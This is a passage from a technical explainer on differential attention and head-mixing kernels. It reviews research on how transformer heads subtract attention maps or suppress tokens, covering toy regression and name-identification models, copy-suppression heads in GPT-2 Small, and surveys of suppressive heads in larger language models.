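Similar maps can be a problem as well as a benefit, because if both attend strongly to the same useful token, subtraction removes part of the signal along with the noise. *DnA* (2026), a study of vision models, reports an average cosine similarity of 0.96 for differential attention, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The paper's alternative, which gives each map its own values, has a similarity of 0.32.

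Subtraction can also amplify errors. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, a disturbance that raises a token's weight by 0.02 in both maps changes the difference by only 0.004. If it raises the weight in one map and lowers it by the same amount in the other, the difference changes by 0.036, almost twice the original disturbance. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) studies inputs that an attacker has altered to exploit this second case. Its theoretical bounds suggest that differential models with few layers are more fragile than ordinary ones, while deep models are more robust because each layer cancels some of the shared disturbance.

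### The 2026 redesign

Ye and colleagues at Microsoft Research published a new version of differential attention in January 2026. It doubles the number of query heads and arranges them in pairs that share keys and values, as in grouped-query attention. Each pair outputs the first head's result minus $\lambda$ times the second's. The model now calculates $\lambda$ for every token and every pair of heads, instead of using one fixed value for a whole layer, and a sigmoid keeps it between 0 and 1.

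The new version also drops per-head normalisation, which the team had found to cause instability in large training runs.

Ye and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time. They report the direction of each effect but no figures:

| Change | Effect on loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract heads with different keys and values | Higher | Much less stable |
| Remove $\lambda$, so the full second map is subtracted | Higher | About as stable |
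| Let $\lambda$ take any value | Higher | Less stable, but better than with different values |
| Use a plain Transformer with the same number of parameters | Higher | Not reported |

Attention to the same token cancels only if both maps use the same value vectors. If both maps give a token a weight of 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1, the token contributes $0.1v_1 - 0.1v_2$, which is zero only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are equal. The alternative design in *DnA* deliberately gives up this cancellation. It was tested on images, so its results do not directly conflict with the instability that Ye and colleagues saw in language models.

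Removing $\lambda$ makes the weights in each row always sum to zero, and the output is extremely small at the start of training, when the two maps are nearly alike. Keeping $\lambda$ but removing the sigmoid leaves both $\lambda$ and the size of the output without an upper limit.

Ye and colleagues consider control over the output's size an important benefit in itself. In an ordinary head, the weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant. In that case, trained models often put most of the weight on the first token, called an attention sink. Suppose both maps give the first token a weight of 0.9. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, its final weight is 0.045, so the head adds little to the residual stream. With $\lambda$ near 0, the same head works like an ordinary one.

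A model can also reduce a head's output without negative weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models achieve a similar effect by adding a learned term to the softmax denominator, and other models multiply each head's output by a learned gate. The published tests of the redesign do not compare it with either method, so it is unclear how much of its advantage comes from subtraction and how much from the ability to reduce a head's output.

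At one trillion training tokens, the loss was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than for a plain Transformer, so perplexity was about 2 to 3% lower. The experiments included a model with about 30 billion parameters, about three billion of them active for each token. Ye and colleagues planned a formal report once the experiments, which were still running at the time, had finished. The original tests at 1.4 billion parameters found a similar gap of 0.025.

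Ordinary heads that share values could in theory learn the same subtraction if their output weights had opposite signs. Ye and colleagues assume that training rarely finds this solution, although *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) describes pairs of ordinary heads that do this.

### Subtraction in larger models

*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), from Motif Technologies, tests whether every head needs its own map to subtract. The models had about 0.9 billion parameters and 48 heads per layer. With 36 main heads sharing 12 subtracted maps (3:1), the average benchmark score was 0.88% higher than with an even split. With 44 main heads and four subtracted maps, it was 2.01% lower. Ratios of 2:1 and 5:1 did slightly worse than the even split, so the small gain at 3:1 may be due to chance.

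The evidence is clearer that several heads can share a subtracted map with little loss. This fits the noise-cancelling account, in which the second map represents a background common to many heads. If the subtraction instead served to give each head negative weights suited to its own task, the map would be harder to share.

The company's 314-billion-parameter model from August 2026 has 64 main heads and 16 subtracted maps in each layer, and it calculates $\lambda$ separately for each token and main head (*Motif 3*, 2026). In tests at about ten billion parameters, this form of attention reached a loss of 3.2 with 9.2% fewer training tokens than a memory-saving form of ordinary attention. The saving is much smaller than the 36% that *Differential Transformer* estimated for three-billion-parameter models, though the two papers used different baselines. The full model differs from its competitors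 in many other ways, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of subtraction.

### One-way subtraction and the free kernel

All these designs subtract in one direction. The second map only ever reduces the first, and it has no output of its own. A two-by-two head kernel is less restricted:

| Design | Multiplier of the second map | When the multiplier is set | Separate output for the second map |
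|---|---|---|---|
| Original differential attention | $-\lambda$, the same for the whole layer | During training | No |
| 2026 redesign | $-\lambda$, between −1 and 0 | For each token | No |
| Motif 3 | $-\lambda$, between −1 and 0 | For each token | No |
| Head kernel | Any positive or negative number | During training | Yes |

A kernel can subtract part of each head's map from the other's. In the earlier three-token example, head 1's map was (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and head 2's was (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). A kernel with rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1) turns them into (0.5, 0.15, −0.15) and (−0.1, 0.15, 0.45). Relative to the other tokens, head 1 now favours token 1 more strongly and gives token 3 a negative weight, while head 2 favours token 3 more strongly and gives token 1 a negative weight. Differential attention would keep only the first map.

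The kernel also meets the condition that Ye and colleagues found essential, because both maps in a row multiply the same head's values. Attention that the heads share can therefore cancel, even if the heads' values differ before mixing.

A kernel cannot adjust to the text. A value of −0.5 applies to every token, whereas the redesign can subtract almost nothing at one token and nearly the whole second map at the next. Because of this difference, the finding that an unlimited $\lambda$ harms training may not apply to kernels.

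In Golovneva and colleagues' comparison, their model had slightly lower perplexity than differential attention. But their model also had key-query kernels, so the difference does not show that being free to subtract in both directions is better.

The free kernel is more useful for testing whether subtraction is the right operation. *NDT* (2026) argues that two maps help because each can specialise in a different aspect of the text, and that a model should add them. It is applied to sentiment analysis, a much narrower task than general language modelling. Differential attention cannot show which operation is better, because its designers chose the minus sign. Free kernels could, but Golovneva and colleagues did not count how many of theirs add maps and how many subtract them.

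## Do small Transformers form these patterns without a kernel?

The scaling pattern needs no kernel, since a plain head can rescale its contribution through its output weights. Contrast is harder to find because a plain model has no number like $w_{12}$ that could turn negative. If one head subtracts from another, the minus sign has to be in the output weights. Several researchers have trained models of one to three layers on artificial tasks, and these models are small enough to check directly.

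### How plain heads can subtract

The regrouped formula from Golovneva and colleagues turns mixed maps into unmixed maps with altered OV matrices, so the OV matrices are the place to look for these patterns in a Transformer without a kernel. If the kernel has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), head 1's matrix stays the same and head 2's becomes $W_{OV}^2 - 0.5\,W_{OV}^1$. Without a kernel, a head 2 with this matrix attends to the same tokens as before and writes its usual output minus half of what head 1 would write if it attended to those tokens.

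If the kernel has rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 1), head 1's matrix stays the same and head 2's becomes $W_{OV}^2 - 0.5\,W_{OV}^1$. A plain head 2 with this matrix attends to the same tokens as before, but writes its usual output minus half of what head 1 would write if head 1 attended to those tokens.

Each new matrix can have up to twice the rank of an old one, so a plain head may need values twice as wide to match it. Golovneva and colleagues note that a mixed pair is still less flexible than two heads of double width, because both new matrices come from the same two old ones. In their main model, a pair of heads has 589,824 value and output weights. Doubling the width would add another 589,824 weights, compared with four for the kernel.

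Extra heads can replace extra width. Four plain heads of normal size reproduce a mixed pair exactly if they pair each of the two maps once with each of the two OV matrices, with the OV matrix in each pairing multiplied by the right kernel value. A larger plain model could therefore learn anything that a head kernel computes after the softmax.

Mixing the logits before the softmax also has a plain equivalent, but it changes the QK matrix, which becomes $w_{11}W_{QK}^1 + w_{12}W_{QK}^2$ for head 1. A negative $w_{12}$ then only changes where the head attends.

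None of this shows whether training makes plain heads subtract. Ye and colleagues assume that it rarely does, because the output weights of two heads would have to converge to exact negatives of each other. They also consider the possibility that plain models do learn to subtract, in which case building the subtraction into the design halves the output matrix and saves about 25% of the attention parameters. Either possibility would favour their design, but they present both as assumptions and don't measure a plain model's output weights.

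### Opposite heads in a regression task

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained plain heads on a task where opposite output weights are useful. Each sequence contains 40 examples. An example consists of five random numbers, $x_\ell$, and an answer, $y_\ell$, which is a weighted sum of the five numbers plus a little noise. The sequence ends with five new numbers, $x_q$, and the model has to predict their answer. The coefficients of the weighted sum change with every sequence, so the model has to work them out from the examples.

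The model is a single attention layer with no feedforward layer, positional information or normalisation. He and colleagues left out normalisation because one layer does not have the gradient problems normalisation is meant to prevent. They trained the model from random weights for 500,000 steps.

The trained weights were simple enough to summarise with two numbers per head. The part of the QK matrix that affects the prediction was a number $\omega$ times the identity matrix, so each logit was $\omega$ times the dot product of $x_\ell$ and $x_q$. The relevant part of the OV matrix had only one non-zero entry, $\mu$, which multiplied the answer $y_\ell$. Each head therefore contributed

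$$\mu \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \text{softmax}(\omega\, x_\ell \cdot x_q)_\ell\; y_\ell$$

where $L$ is the number of examples. The scaled identity in the QK matrix should not be confused with the identity-with-scaling pattern in a head kernel. The QK matrix acts on the five input numbers within one head, while the kernel acts on the maps of different heads.

Within each head, $\omega$ and $\mu$ had the same sign. A positive head attends most to examples that resemble $x_q$ and adds their answers. A negative head attends most to examples that point away from $x_q$ and subtracts their answers. The two-head model learned one of each, with nearly equal and opposite weights:

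| Model | $\omega$ | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| Two heads, positive head | 0.13 | 3.50 |
| Two heads, negative head | −0.13 | −3.50 |

Both heads use the same values $y_\ell$, so their combined output is 3.50 times the difference between their attention maps, applied to those values. A head kernel with the row (1, −1) would produce the same difference. So this plain model learns the contrastive pattern, with the minus sign in its output weights.

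### Why opposite heads predict better

Write $s_\ell$ for the dot product $x_\ell \cdot x_q$, $\bar s$ for its average over the examples, and $b$ for the size of $\omega$. When $b$ is small, $e^{b s_\ell}$ is close to $1 + b s_\ell$, so the softmax weights are approximately

$$\text{softmax}(b s)_\ell \approx \frac{1 + b s_\ell}{L(1 + b\bar s)} \approx \frac{1}{L}\big(1 + b(s_\ell - \bar s)\big)$$

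The weight has a constant part, $1/L$, which every example gets whether or not it is relevant, and a part that depends on the score. For the negative head, $b$ changes sign but the constant part does not. Subtracting the two maps removes the constant and doubles the rest:

$$\text{softmax}(b s)_\ell - \text{softmax}(-b s)_\ell \approx \frac{2b}{L}(s_\ell - \bar s)$$

For example, take four examples with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and let $b$ be 0.1:

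| Score | Positive head's map | Negative head's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| −1 | 0.22 | 0.27 | −0.05 |
| −2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Each map on its own is nearly flat, but the difference is almost exactly proportional to the score.

Multiplying by $\mu$ and the answers gives the model's prediction:

$$\hat y_q \approx \frac{2\mu b}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar x)\cdot x_q$$

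where $\bar x$ is the average of the $x_\ell$. This is the prediction from one step of gradient descent. Suppose a statistician starts with all five coefficients at zero, measures the squared error on the 40 examples (with $\bar x$ subtracted from each input), and moves the coefficients one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The new coefficients are $\frac{\eta}{L}\sum_\ell y_\ell (x_\ell - \bar x)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Applying them to $x_q$ gives the formula above, with $\eta = 2\mu b$.

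The learned values agree well with this account. They give a step size of 0.887. The theory in He et al. puts the best step size at $1/(1 + (1+\sigma^2)d/L)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This equals 0.879 for their settings of $d = 5$, $L = 40$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$.

A single head cannot remove the constant part. If it used the positive head's weights, its prediction would include 3.5 times the average answer in the sequence, which is almost unrelated to $x_q$. That average is typically about 0.17 away from zero, so it would add an error of about 0.6 to answers whose typical size is 1. The one-head model instead ended up with a smaller $\mu$ and a larger $\omega$. This reduces the error from the average, but the softmax is no longer close to linear.

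The constant part is the simplest case of the unwanted weight that differential attention is meant to cancel. Subtracting the whole second map raised the loss in Ye and colleagues' language models, but it works here because the output weights grew large enough to make up for the small difference between the maps.

He and colleagues compared softmax with linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights and can take the same gradient step with one head. A pair of opposite softmax heads can produce the negative weights that a single softmax head cannot. As the number of examples in a sequence rose above the 40 used in training, the error of linear attention increased, while the error of softmax attention kept falling.

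### How training finds the opposite heads

The heads separate because the loss penalises any constant part that is left over. He and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the loss in terms of the two numbers for each head $h$:

$$\sigma^2 + \Big(1-\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h\Big)^2 + \frac{1+\sigma^2}{L}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{d^k}{k!}\Big(\sum_h \mu_h\,\omega_h^{\,k}\Big)^2$$

The second term is small when $\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h$ is close to 1. Gradient descent increases that sum by moving each head's $\mu$ in the direction of its $\omega$ and vice versa, so the two end up with the same sign.

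The $k=0$ part of the last term is proportional to $(\sum_h \mu_h)^2$. Its gradient is the same for every head, so it shifts all the output weights equally until they sum to zero. The $k=2$ part contains $\sum_h \mu_h\omega_h^2$. Once the output weights sum to zero, this part and all the other even parts also disappear if $\omega_h$ has the same magnitude in every active head.

Putting the learned values into the formula gives a loss of about 0.38 for one head and 0.22 for two. Noise that no model could predict accounts for 0.10 of each loss.

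The same solution can be spread over different numbers of heads. In a run with four heads, one became positive, two became negative, and the fourth faded until its QK and OV weights were close to zero. The three active heads had an $\omega$ of about the same size, 0.13. The positive head's output weight was about 3.5, and those of the two negative heads added up to about −3.5. The model therefore made the same predictions as the two-head model, and the extra heads did not reduce the error. Whether a head fades depends on chance, including the random starting weights.

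In this run, no two active heads have output weights that are exact negatives of each other. Only the total has to be zero, and the gradient pushes it there without any head having to match another. This weakens Ye and colleagues' argument that subtraction is hard to learn because it requires an exact match.

It does not refute their view of language models. In the regression model, only six of each head's OV weights affect the prediction, and training reduces five of them to zero. In Golovneva and colleagues' main model, one head has 147,456 output weights. The regression task also gives a strong and constant reason to subtract, because the average answer is almost always useless. In ordinary text, the average of the values may sometimes help predict the next word.

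When He and colleagues changed the task to use correlated inputs, the QK matrices were no longer multiples of the identity and resembled the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, but one head was still positive and the other negative. Replacing the exponential in softmax with other functions changed the individual weights, but the step size stayed between 0.88 and 1.01.

In one task, the model had to predict two answers at once, each depending on four of six inputs. With four heads, it used one pair of heads with opposite signs for each answer. With three, one head was negative for the first answer and positive for the second, so a head's sign for one answer can't be assumed to hold for the other.

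### The sum and difference of two names

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, found a different kind of contrast in a task closer to language. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then continues "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Adhikari reduced such sentences to a start marker, two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker after which the model predicts the other name. Six possible names give 30 ordered pairs, and either name in a pair can be repeated, so there are 60 sequences.

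The model has one attention layer with two heads, and again no feedforward layers or normalisation. The residual stream has eight numbers at each position, and each head has four dimensions. It had perfect accuracy. A model with a single eight-dimensional head has the same number of parameters, but it could only narrow the answer down to the two names in the sequence, giving each a probability of about 50%.

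Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so perfect accuracy means the model solved the whole task as defined. It does not show that the method would work for new names or longer sentences.

At the final position, the first head attends to the two names at the start. The second attends to the repeated name and to the earlier occurrence of the correct one. Adhikari compared what each head writes with the vectors for the two names. The first head's output is closest to their sum, and the second head's output is closest to the correct name minus the repeated one. If the two heads wrote exactly these vectors at equal strength, the total would be

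$$(e_{\text{correct}} + e_{\text{repeated}}) + (e_{\text{correct}} - e_{\text{repeated}}) = 2\,e_{\text{correct}}$$

Adhikari warns that this reading is "not foolproof", because the second head's output also has some component along the correct name and some along the sum. The first is unsurprising, since even a pure difference contains the correct name.

Because the output has a component along the sum, the two names' weights are not equal and opposite. Suppose the second head writes $p$ times the correct name's vector plus $q$ times the repeated name's, and the two vectors have equal length and are at right angles. The output is closer to the difference than to the sum only if $p$ and $q$ have opposite signs. Values such as $p = 1$ and $q = -0.5$ would fit, and the head would then lower the repeated name's score by less than it raised the correct name's.

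Adhikari also converted each head's QK and OV matrices to map tokens to tokens, then examined their eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means that the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along some direction, a negative one means that it also reverses them, and a pair of complex ones means that it rotates vectors. The score in the table is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from −1 to 1, where −1 means that all the eigenvalues are negative.

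| Head | Main QK eigenvalues | QK score | OV eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (sum) | −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i | −0.06 | Copying, with no reversal or rotation |
| Second (difference) | −17.5 | −0.65 | Half positive, half complex with negative real parts |

The value of −17.5 belongs to the QK matrix, so it affects which tokens the head attends to and is not evidence of subtraction. The relevant values are the OV eigenvalues, which are mixed for the second head. They suggest that it copies a token in some directions and reverses it in others, which agrees with the incomplete contrast in its output.

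Small Transformers can also solve the task without the division between sum and difference. A two-head model without information about position reached about 70% accuracy, and its heads had similar attention maps, both favouring the correct name. A two-layer model with one head per layer instead passed information from the first head to the second. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries reduced accuracy by about 100%. Doing the same for the values reduced it by 93%, and for the keys by 27%.

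### Subtracting maps and subtracting tokens

The two models subtract different things. In He and colleagues' model, the heads apply opposite weights to the same values, so their joint output is

$$\mu\sum_\ell (A^+_\ell - A^-_\ell)\,y_\ell$$

where $A^+$ and $A^-$ are the two attention maps. An example with equal weight in both maps contributes nothing, whatever its answer is. Differential attention and contrastive head kernels work in the same way.

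In Adhikari's model, the second head's OV matrix turns attention to a name into a lower score for that name. The attention weights are all positive, and the subtraction happens between token directions in the residual stream. No row of a head kernel can represent this, because a kernel multiplies whole maps and the sign here depends on what the head writes. A suppressive head also doesn't need to be paired with another head. *Copy Suppression* examines one in the language model GPT-2 Small that lowers the score of almost any token it attends to.

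For two plain heads to subtract one attention map from another, their OV matrices must be close to negative multiples of each other, at least for the information that matters to the task. Adhikari's two heads don't meet this condition, because one copies in every direction and the other reverses only some directions. Adhikari's model is therefore evidence that small Transformers learn to contrast tokens, but only He and colleagues' model shows the contrastive pattern found in kernels.

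*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes an earlier case that falls between the two. In 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team trained a two-head model on patterns like "keep … in", which a single head handles badly because the current word does not affect its OV matrix. In the trained model, the second head writes the negative of the first head's contribution except when the earlier token is the one all the patterns share, so the two OV matrices are opposites for most tokens but not all.

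The same post presents another two-head model, which solves its task by adding the heads' contributions. The model has to report which two of four special tokens occurred in a sequence. Each head attends to whichever special token present ranks highest in its own ordering, and the two orderings are roughly reversed. Each head then raises the scores of pairs that contain its token, and only the correct pair gets a strong increase from both. One author later became much less impressed with the work, partly because a single head with four dimensions can solve the task. The model is still a useful counterexample to the idea that two heads trained together always become opposites.

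### Negative similarity heads

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (Bhargav and Gu, 2024) gives a clear early example of subtraction by a whole layer of heads. The model has three layers of eight heads, as well as feedforward layers, and is trained to predict sequences of vectors. Within each sequence, every vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a fixed vector. The multiple and the added vector differ between sequences, so the model has to infer them.

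The first layer makes a rough estimate by adding between 2.1 and 2.5 times the previous vector to the current one. The second layer matters little. When Bhargav and Gu replaced its heads' outputs with their averages, the mean squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002.

In the last layer, the QK matrices look like the identity and the OV matrices look like the negative identity, so each head attends to vectors similar to the current one and subtracts them. Bhargav and Gu call these "negative similarity heads" and suggest that they correct an overestimate from the first layer. When a sequence alternates between two directions, the heads attend to every second vector, as this account predicts.

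To test the QK half of this account, they took the five last-layer heads whose QK matrices most resembled the identity and replaced those matrices with random ones constructed to approximate the identity. The error stayed at 0.0001, so it did not depend on anything else in the original QK matrices.

The evidence for the OV half is less direct. It consists of how the matrices look, their eigenvalue scores, and the finding that the heads' outputs point away from the correct answer. Bhargav and Gu did not test whether replacing the OV matrices with a negative identity would change the error.

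Like the second head in Adhikari's model, these heads subtract vectors rather than subtracting one map from another. All eight do this in parallel, and none has a positive partner in the same layer.

Unlike the regression and name models, this one has layer normalisation, which makes its weights harder to interpret. Bhargav and Gu merged the learned scaling factors into the neighbouring matrices before examining those matrices, but layer normalisation also divides each vector by its standard deviation, which depends on the input. The OV matrices therefore show the direction in which a head pushes the prediction, but the size of the push varies between sequences.

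## Do pretrained language models contain heads that copy and heads that subtract?

The regression, name and recurrence models learned to subtract on artificial tasks. Language models trained on ordinary text also contain heads that lower the score of a word they attend to, and others that raise it. Researchers can look for both kinds in the weights without running the model.

### Reading a head from its weights

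An OV matrix turns one residual-stream vector into another, and a person can read neither vector directly. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply it by the model's first and last matrices. The embedding matrix $E$ turns each token into a vector, and the unembedding matrix $U$ turns a vector into a score for every possible next token:

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

Apart from the rescaling by layer normalisation, the entry $M_{st}$ is the amount the head adds to the score of token $t$ when it attends only to token $s$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so it has to be summarised.

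One way to summarise $M$ is by its diagonal, where the entry $M_{ss}$ is the effect of attending to word $s$ on that same word's score. The head copies if the diagonal is mostly positive and suppresses if it is mostly negative.

The eigenvalue score, which Adhikari and Bhargav and Gu used on their small models, reduces the matrix to one number:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

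The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $M$. Their sum equals the sum of $M$'s diagonal entries, so the numerator is the total effect of all tokens on their own scores. A ratio near +1 suggests copying, and one near −1 suggests suppression.

Suppose a vocabulary has only two words, "cat" and "dog". Each row of the table describes a different head:

| Attending to "cat" changes (cat, dog) by | Attending to "dog" changes (cat, dog) by | Eigenvalues | Score |
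|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3 and 1 | +1 |
| −2, −1 | −1, −2 | −3 and −1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 and −1 | 0 |
| 4, 3 | −2, −1 | 2 and 1 | +1 |

The top head copies and the one below it suppresses. The head with a copying score of 0 still raises the score of "dog" after "cat" and of "cat" after "dog". The last head has a perfect copying score even though attending to "dog" lowers the score of "dog".

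Elhage and colleagues warn that cases like the last one can occur when a matrix's eigenvectors are not at right angles, so they treat a high score as strong evidence of copying but not proof. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models copy. Chance is unlikely to explain this result, because random weights would give about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones.

### How far the analogy with kernels goes

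Copying corresponds to the identity-with-scaling pattern, since the head passes on what it attends to, scaled by some amount. Suppression corresponds to the contrastive pattern in that both subtract, but a suppressive head, like the second head in Adhikari's model, subtracts from a token's score rather than from another head's attention map.

A head can also have one property without the other. For example, a kernel row of (1, 0) leaves a head's attention map unchanged whatever its OV matrix contains, so the head could still suppress every word it attends to.

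### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

The best-known suppressive head is L10H7 in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10, both counted from zero. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its main function with the phrase "All's fair in love and". Earlier layers predict "love" again because it has just occurred. L10H7 then attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

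The OV matrix shows the suppression. McDougall and colleagues calculated $M$ using the output of the first feedforward layer in place of the raw embedding. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the head's effect on the token it attends to is among its ten most negative effects, and for 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%.

These percentages describe an idealised head that attends to one token at a time, at a position that holds information about that token alone. To check them on real text, McDougall and colleagues searched a large set of web pages for cases where L10H7 attended strongly to a token. In 78.24% of these cases, the token was among the ten that the head suppressed most, so the weights are a good guide to this head's behaviour.

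The head attends to "love" at that moment because of its QK matrix. When the query is a token's unembedding vector, which represents the model's prediction of that token, the best-matching key belongs to the same token for 95.72% of the vocabulary. L10H7 therefore attends to earlier occurrences of whatever word the model is about to predict.

In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 comes closest to one head subtracting what other heads contribute. It responds to the output of earlier layers, and how much it subtracts depends on what they predict. A head kernel, by contrast, combines heads in the same layer with fixed weights.

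McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect this account explains by removing everything else. They kept only the part of each attended token's output that lowered that token's own score. They also kept only the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. The reduced head retained 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. Restricting only the output retained 81.1%, and restricting only the tokens retained 95.2%, so most of the unexplained effect comes from other parts of the head's output.

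### Heads that favour the wrong name

Wang and colleagues had already identified L10H7 in 2022, when they traced how GPT-2 Small handles the two-name task that Adhikari later simplified. If a sentence mentions John and Mary and then continues "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", several "name mover" heads copy the correct answer, "John", to the output. Wang and colleagues also found "negative name movers", including L10H7 and L11H10, which lower the score of "John", making the wrong answer more likely.

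Copy suppression explains why the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. They lower a name's score because other heads have copied it, whether or not it is correct. In this task the copied name is correct, so suppression does harm, but not enough to change the model's first choice. In ordinary text the copied word is often wrong, so suppressing it can help. McDougall and colleagues sampled from the completions where L10H7 helped most, and about 80% of the sample were examples of copy suppression.

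The negative heads can also make ablation understate how much a copying head contributes. Removing the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, which partly makes up for the loss. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of this compensation to L10H7 and L11H10.

### How common are suppressive heads?

L10H7 is one head in a small, old model. McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and weaker signs in Pythia, a family of open models built for research. In a much broader survey, *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) examined six models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

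Elhelo and Geva use the same matrix $M$ but replace the eigenvalue score with tests for 20 specific relations, such as a word to itself, a country to its capital, or a verb to its past tense. These tests can detect a head that links "cat" to "dog", which the eigenvalue score rates as zero. In most of the models, a head passes the copying test for a word if the largest entry in the word's row of $M$ belongs to the word itself. For other relations, the target has to be among the ten largest. A head counts as implementing a relation if at least 15% of the word pairs pass. To find suppression, they reverse the sign of every entry and repeat the tests.

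Between 20% and 36% of the classified heads implement at least one suppressive relation. This count includes heads that work differently from L10H7, such as one that lowers the capital's score after a country's name, and many heads have several functions. In GPT-2 XL, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from more than one of the four broad categories: knowledge, grammar and vocabulary, translation, and simple operations such as copying.

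For heads that raise scores, the weight-based measure agrees well with behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and the heads' outputs on short prompts was 0.95 for copying names and about 0.75 for copying in general. Removing the name-copying heads from Pythia 12B cut its accuracy at copying names from 100% to 24%. Removing the same number of random heads had no effect, and accuracy on other tasks stayed at about 90%.

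The Llama 3.1 models use grouped-query attention, so several heads share the same keys and values. Elhelo and Geva found that heads in a group often implement the same relation or its suppressive variant. If one head raises a word and another in its group lowers the same word, the pair in effect subtracts one attention map from the other for that relation. Ye and colleagues assumed that ordinary training rarely produces this contrastive pattern. Elhelo and Geva do not say how many groups contain an opposed pair, so their survey doesn't settle how common the pattern is, but heads that share keys and values are a natural place to look for it.

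### Copying develops before suppression

McDougall and colleagues did not know why suppressive heads form. One of their hypotheses was that models first learn to copy crudely and then develop heads that suppress this copying. They suggested testing this on model checkpoints from different points in training.

*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) examines such versions of Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion parameters. It compares the scores the models give the two names in the same kind of sentence that Wang and colleagues used. Early in training, all three models get worse than chance. After 2,000 steps, the smallest gives the correct name the higher score in only 32% of cases, although its general prediction loss falls throughout this period.

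Copying heads are one cause. Dahiya and Blondin picked out heads that seemed to favour the repeated name, then replaced their outputs with averages from sentences in which no name was repeated. In all three models, the correct name became more likely relative to the wrong one. They also replaced the information these heads received from the first mention of the repeated name with information from the other name. The heads' contribution shifted to the other name, which shows that the heads were copying a name's identity.

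At that stage, the head that later suppresses the repeated name is almost inactive. The table follows this head, L8H9, in the smallest model:

| Training step | Attention to the repeated name's second mention | Direct effect on that name's score |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 93.4% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then put the head's weights from the end of training into the model from step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. The correct name's score minus the wrong name's rose from an average of −0.75 to +0.85, which closed 35% of the gap to the fully trained model's +3.79. In the larger models, the same operation closed 68% and 41% of the gap.

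The order of events fits the hypothesis of crude copying followed by suppression, but does not prove that copying causes suppression to develop. Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data might determine the order instead. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to alter the copying during training and see whether suppression changed.

A head that subtracts can help or harm the answer, depending on which name's score it lowers. L8H9 improves the answer by lowering the score of the wrong name, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small lower the score of the correct one.

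### Ruling out digits in Sudoku

One head can both raise and lower scores in a more rule-bound setting. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer Transformer only on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. It predicts the next token as a language model does, though it is not one in the usual sense, and each of its 729 main tokens places one digit in one cell. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

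Many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one part of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. If a column already contains a 5, a head that covers that column lowers the scores for placing a 5 in any of its cells, and otherwise raises them.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three heads by replacing their outputs with averages. The scores of illegal moves rose in the area that each head covered, and fell slightly in a comparable area elsewhere:

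| Head | Area covered | Change within the area | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

The diagonal of $M$ would miss most of this suppression. "5 in row 1, column 4" and "5 in row 2, column 4" are different tokens, so when a head attends to one and lowers the other, the effect appears off the diagonal. These heads also read vectors that earlier layers have changed, and a calculation from raw embeddings leaves out those changes.

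### Identity heads

An "identity head" is a head whose attention map is close to diagonal, so each position attends mostly to itself. The term is easy to confuse with the identity-with-scaling pattern. An identity pattern in a head kernel means only that the head keeps its own map, which can have any shape.

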